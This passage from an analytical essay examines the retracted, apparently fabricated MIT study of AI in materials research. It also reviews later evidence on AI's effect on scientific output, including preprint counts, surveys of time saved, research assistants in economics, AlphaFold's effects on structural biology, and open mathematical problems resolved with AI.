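The contradictions inside the paper are more telling, and checking them takes little more than a calculator:

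- In the table meant to show that the three waves were alike, metals specialists make up 34% of the first two waves but only 20% of the third. Toner-Rodgers gives the largest difference between waves on a standard scale as 0.04. The correct figure is about 0.32. Chance could easily produce the imbalance, but it can't explain the wrong number.
- One estimate in the quality table is about twice its standard error, yet he marks it as significant at the 1% level, which requires a ratio of about 2.6.
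- In the regression behind his claim about judgment, a scientist of average skill gains only 0.15% from the tool, if one reads the table on the same scale that he uses for the 14.8 points. That is very hard to square with an average gain of 44%.

The timing is also a problem. He said the main estimates came from the last five months of data, February to June 2024. By then, even the third wave would have had the tool for about nine months, so there were no teams still waiting for it to compare with those that had it. That simple comparison is what makes a randomised rollout convincing. He used a model with a time lag to get around this, but such a model needs extra assumptions about how quickly the tool starts to work.

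Changes between earlier drafts, which few people saw, were another warning sign. Dugan and Lahart found that between the April and September 2024 versions, the number of teams fell from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation done by AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. A researcher may have honest reasons to drop teams or reclassify tasks, but a supervisor should ask about the loss of 200 teams.

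### What is established and what people infer

MIT never published its review, citing student privacy law and its own policies. It has therefore never said publicly that Toner-Rodgers invented the data. It came closest when it said it had asked for the paper's withdrawal to limit "the effects of misconduct".

He has given other students a different explanation. In a May 2025 WhatsApp message reported by Dugan and Lahart, he said that the data were real and came from a large materials company. He said the company had wanted to pull out, so he faked the agreement that allowed him to use its data. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty" and said he should have abandoned the paper. He didn't respond to the Journal's calls and messages.

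Corning and 3M both told the Journal that they hadn't run the experiment or given him data. These denials don't rule out a different company, but none has come forward, and his story doesn't explain why he would register a domain name that looked like Corning's. Nor does it explain the contradictions in the tables, although a careless student with real data could have made some of those mistakes. Dugan and Lahart conclude that he apparently invented the whole study. That is by far the most likely explanation, but it is still an inference, as is The BS Detector's suggestion that he used the domain to send himself fake emails or create documents to show his supervisors.

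Even if Toner-Rodgers had real data, outsiders can't check them, and the analysis is unreliable anyway. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* advises readers to treat his study as containing no information and to undo any change of mind it caused. Its writer had initially taken the findings at face value. The study isn't evidence that AI tools fail either, even if it was fabricated.

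### What changed at MIT and in economics

The Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* (2025) was written by a critic who had read the paper through to the appendices and publicly questioned it months before May. The critic asked whether a first-year student could really have classified 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand, in several technical fields he didn't know. The critic also asked whether even Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist famous for huge datasets, had ever done so much in one year without co-authors or research assistants. Others had similar suspicions but shared them only in private. Some told the critic that even asking such questions was a breach of etiquette, because it hinted at fraud.

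The blogger behind The BS Detector proposes asking every researcher with private company data how they got it, so that nobody is singled out. Banks similarly ask home buyers where their deposit came from. The blogger doesn't want a new approval process, which would slow down honest researchers and probably wouldn't stop determined cheats. The blogger would also like arXiv to allow comments, so that a materials scientist who spots a problem can alert the economists who are citing the paper. The blogger doubts that peer review would have caught the problems in this paper, because an economics journal might not have sent it to anyone who knew materials science.

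Dugan and Lahart report that economics professors at MIT have discussed raising the standards for graduate students' papers, including by examining the raw data. Students are going out of their way to show that their work is genuine. Acemoglu expects economists to become "more paranoid". Inspecting raw data would help, but a student who fabricates a study may be able to fabricate the data files too, and Toner-Rodgers admits to having faked the data-use agreement. A supervisor would do better to contact the company directly, using an address that didn't come from the student.

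## What has been measured since: output, time saved and new bottlenecks

When MIT disavowed the Toner-Rodgers study, economists lost the one experiment they thought they had from a working laboratory. Since then, researchers have counted preprints, hours saved, research assistants, protein structures and solved mathematical problems. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as growth divided by research effort, and none of these counts measures that. Most track what scientists produce, but not how much each item adds to growth.

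### Papers per researcher

The best-known figures come from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in the journal Science in December 2025. They studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal. After scientists began writing with language models, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social sciences and law), relative to similar authors who hadn't.

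Nobody had recorded who used a language model, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. If the wording of a later abstract resembled GPT-3.5's closely enough, they counted its author as an adopter from that month on.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that this rule produces an apparent rise in output even if language models have no effect. Each paper submitted is another chance to trigger the detector, so an author who submits five in a month has five chances and one who submits none has no chance.

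Suppose a researcher writes one paper a month on average, with some busy months and some empty ones, and never uses a language model. The detector is useless and flags one paper in five at random. In an average month the researcher writes 0.8 papers that escape the detector and 0.2 that don't. But the months before the first flag contain no flagged papers, by definition, which leaves only the 0.8. If papers arrive at random, the averages look like this:

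| Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT, when flagging hasn't started | 1.0 |
| From ChatGPT's release until the first flag | 0.8 |
| Month of the first flag | 1.9 |
| All later months | 1.0 |

Kusumegi and colleagues used the month before the first flag as their baseline. Here they would have measured a 25% rise, from 0.8 to 1.0, for a researcher whose habits never changed.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and got an average rise of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with random flags, they still got 35%. Flagging abstracts for an ordinary word such as "data" or "find" gave 45%. They also ran their version of the detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found a 12% rise.

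The objection also applies to the differences Kusumegi and colleagues found between groups of authors. They reported gains of 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, and concluded that language models help most where writing in English is hardest. That may be true, but the false rise grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, so if it flags one group's abstracts more often, that group will seem to gain more.

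Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They accept that the distortion is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They ran several tests designed to get around it. In the simplest, they compared the output of authors flagged by the detector in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. In the example above, both periods average 1.0, so the test would show no change if the detector were useless. They found a rise of 17%, or 25% with a stricter threshold for flagging, while the same test on data from before ChatGPT gave −0.9% and 0.0%. However, this test has no comparison group, so it counts any general rise in submissions between 2022 and 2024 as an effect of AI.

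Their lagged-use test doesn't need adoption dates. It relates an author's output in one quarter to how machine-like the same author's abstracts were in the quarter before, allowing for the author's usual output and for changes that affect everyone. On all three measures they tried, more signs of AI were followed by more papers. In a placebo test on data from before ChatGPT, the relationship was negative and not statistically significant. This offers limited reassurance because the placebo estimate is imprecise. With the stricter threshold, it was −0.101, further from zero than the main estimate of +0.071. Still, a negative bias would make the test understate the effect of AI.

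The lowest estimate, a gap of about 7%, comes from comparing new adopters with authors who had been equally productive that month but whom the detector hadn't yet flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues call this a lower bound because some of the comparison group later used AI themselves.

The critics have probably discredited the original percentages, but not the association. The estimates that avoid the dating problem range from about 7% to 25%, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they are defending the existence and direction of the link rather than its size. They don't claim it is causal. A researcher whose career is taking off might write more papers and adopt new tools at the same time.

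Even if AI caused researchers to produce 25% more papers, that wouldn't be a 25% gain in research productivity, because the extra papers may contain less. In the original article, Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers therefore have more papers to read and can't rely on the prose to sort them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and records on the subject and concluded that trustworthy evaluation, not writing, is now the constraint in scholarly publishing.

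In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked vocabulary, structure, reasoning and teamwork across the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The use of some words shifted, but most trends carried on after 2022. Their analysis might not detect a scientist who wrote the same kind of paper in half the time.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in Nature) found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but study a narrower range of topics as a group. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a combined measure of novelty and citations. Both findings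 can be true, since individual papers can become more original even as the overall range of topics narrows. However, selection bias could affect both comparisons.

### Hours saved and untested hypotheses

Surveys come closer to measuring research effort, because they ask about scientists' time. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Most of that time went back into research. In a 40-hour week, this would mean doing 40 hours' work in about 33. If the freed hours were as productive as the rest, output would rise by about 21%.

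There are good reasons to expect smaller savings. Nobody timed the scientists, and 15 of the report's 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer or affiliation. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

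The survey is more informative about bottlenecks. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. This is roughly what the models of testing capacity predict when ideas become easier to generate but not easier to test.

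A growing backlog isn't a loss, though, if scientists can tell which hypotheses to test first. To find out whether they can, Codreanu and colleagues would need to know how many tests the scientists ran and how many succeeded, before and after they started using AI.

Usage figures are even weaker evidence of results. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics in January 2026. That shows demand, but heavy use doesn't necessarily lead to discoveries.

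### Economists and their assistants

Economists have also studied AI's effect on their own output. Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang used records of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), signs of AI in the text, and a survey of 227 economists. They found only weak evidence that AI had raised the average number of working papers, according to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap Among Economists* (2026). Where exposure to AI was higher, economists who had no research assistants came closer to matching the output of those who did, but juniors lagged further behind seniors. Juniors used AI more heavily, so Jiang and Wang think seniors benefited more from using it.

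The economist Arin Dube had reached a similar view in March. According to a summary of his posts, *Arin Dube Thread* (2026), he argued that language models hadn't lifted the number of NBER papers or submissions to the top economics journals above trend. He thinks the models can replace good research assistants but not good ideas, and that a shortage of assistants never held economists back.

If AI replaces research assistants, research productivity could rise without any increase in papers, because research effort would fall. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, looked for signs of such replacement in the acknowledgements of 11,718 NBER papers issued from 2018 to October 2026. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after. Part of that drop may be a return to normal, since the share was unusually high in 2021 and 2022. Compared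 with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall was 2 to 2.5 percentage points and borderline statistically significant.

NBER's series on statistical methods differs from the rest of the data. Between 29% and 52% of its papers credited a research assistant each year up to 2025. In 2026 only 2 of 28 did, and 8 of the 28 disclosed using AI. Wallsten found this after looking through every programme, so it could be chance. His own study may be a better sign of what is possible, because Claude carried it out under his direction, from collecting the papers to drafting the text.

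*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) compared papers by the same economist and found that AI use went with more research assistants, not fewer. Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.548 more named assistants than papers that didn't, which credited 0.83 on average. The whole difference came from papers whose authors had used AI for work such as coding and data analysis, rather than only for writing. Those papers were also longer, mostly because of longer appendices.

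Fourie's explanation is that easier analysis leads economists to take on bigger studies, which then need more people. But the causation could run the other way, since large projects may use more of everything, including software and staff. His results and Wallsten's don't really conflict, because one compares projects and the other compares years. Neither observed hours or pay, so an assistant who now does half the work would still count as one assistant.

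### What AlphaFold did to laboratory work

The best evidence about laboratories concerns DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Working out the structure of one protein by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. In July 2021 biologists suddenly gained free access to predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. This makes protein structure a likely place to find AI replacing an expensive laboratory procedure.

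Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that biologists have so far gone on solving protein structures by experiment at nearly the same rate. They acknowledge that this may partly be habit, because senior scientists often prefer the work they trained for. But many biologists used the AI predictions to help with their experiments. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, they can start from a template, traditionally a similar protein whose structure is already known. Where no such protein existed, the use of templates rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

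Hill and Stein also followed the research that builds on these structures. Only about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their main database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the others, and by more than 35% by 2024. This design avoids much of the selection bias in the preprint studies because it compares groups of proteins, rather than scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't.

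However, the figure is relative, so it would have risen even if biologists had only switched from solved proteins to unsolved ones, without doing more research overall. It is better evidence that AlphaFold redirected research than that it increased the amount.

The effect also does not seem to extend to medicine. Hill and Stein found no increase in early experiments testing whether potential drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins, although the estimates are noisy and drug companies often keep such experiments private. Hill and Stein suggest that another bottleneck explains the result, since biologists first have to establish which of these proteins matter in disease.

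*Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, an online essay, describes a study in which AlphaFold 2 users submitted 45–49% more protein structures. That is hard to attribute to the tool, because the total number of structures submitted barely changed. Selection is a likely explanation, since Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, also found that protein-structure papers had more experienced lead authors on average after AI arrived, which could mean fewer openings for newcomers.

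None of these researchers randomly assigned access to an AI tool. Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered a randomized trial with a recruitment target of over 400 students in economics-related fields and baseline tests of writing and literature search. The trial can show whether AI helps students with research tasks, but it can't replace the evidence Toner-Rodgers claimed to have, because its participants don't make or test anything in a laboratory.

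### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and its open problems have recently been resolved much faster than before. The blogger djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most they resolved in any one of those years was four, so the recent pace is about 16 times the previous record. Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

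This count measures output but not the effort behind it. If AI companies put in 20 times as much effort as mathematicians did in that record year, problems solved per unit of effort fell. Many of the solutions may also never affect anyone's income, so the count is weaker evidence about economic growth than a count of approved drugs would be.

The mathematics results are much better as evidence about bottlenecks. AI has helped chemists and biologists propose candidates faster, but they then have to wait for experiments. Mathematicians don't, and their output of solved problems has jumped. This is what the weak-links models would predict, although the need for experiments isn't the only difference between the fields. A famous open problem has already been chosen and stated precisely, so AI could skip the stage that Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep doing longest.

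Jiang and Wang found little change in the average output of economists, most of whom don't need a laboratory. This suggests that not needing one isn't enough for large gains from AI. An economist's code can run perfectly and still support a false conclusion. Software can't certify that conclusion as it can a proof, so other economists have to read the paper and argue about it. On this view, large gains should come first in fields where software can check the finished result, such as theoretical computer science, and later in fields that depend on expert judgment, whether or not they need laboratories.

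Timing could explain some of the contrast, though. Wallsten points out that NBER issues papers well after the research ends and economists need time to learn how to supervise AI. Work on many of the papers in these studies must have begun before the models behind the mathematical results existed.
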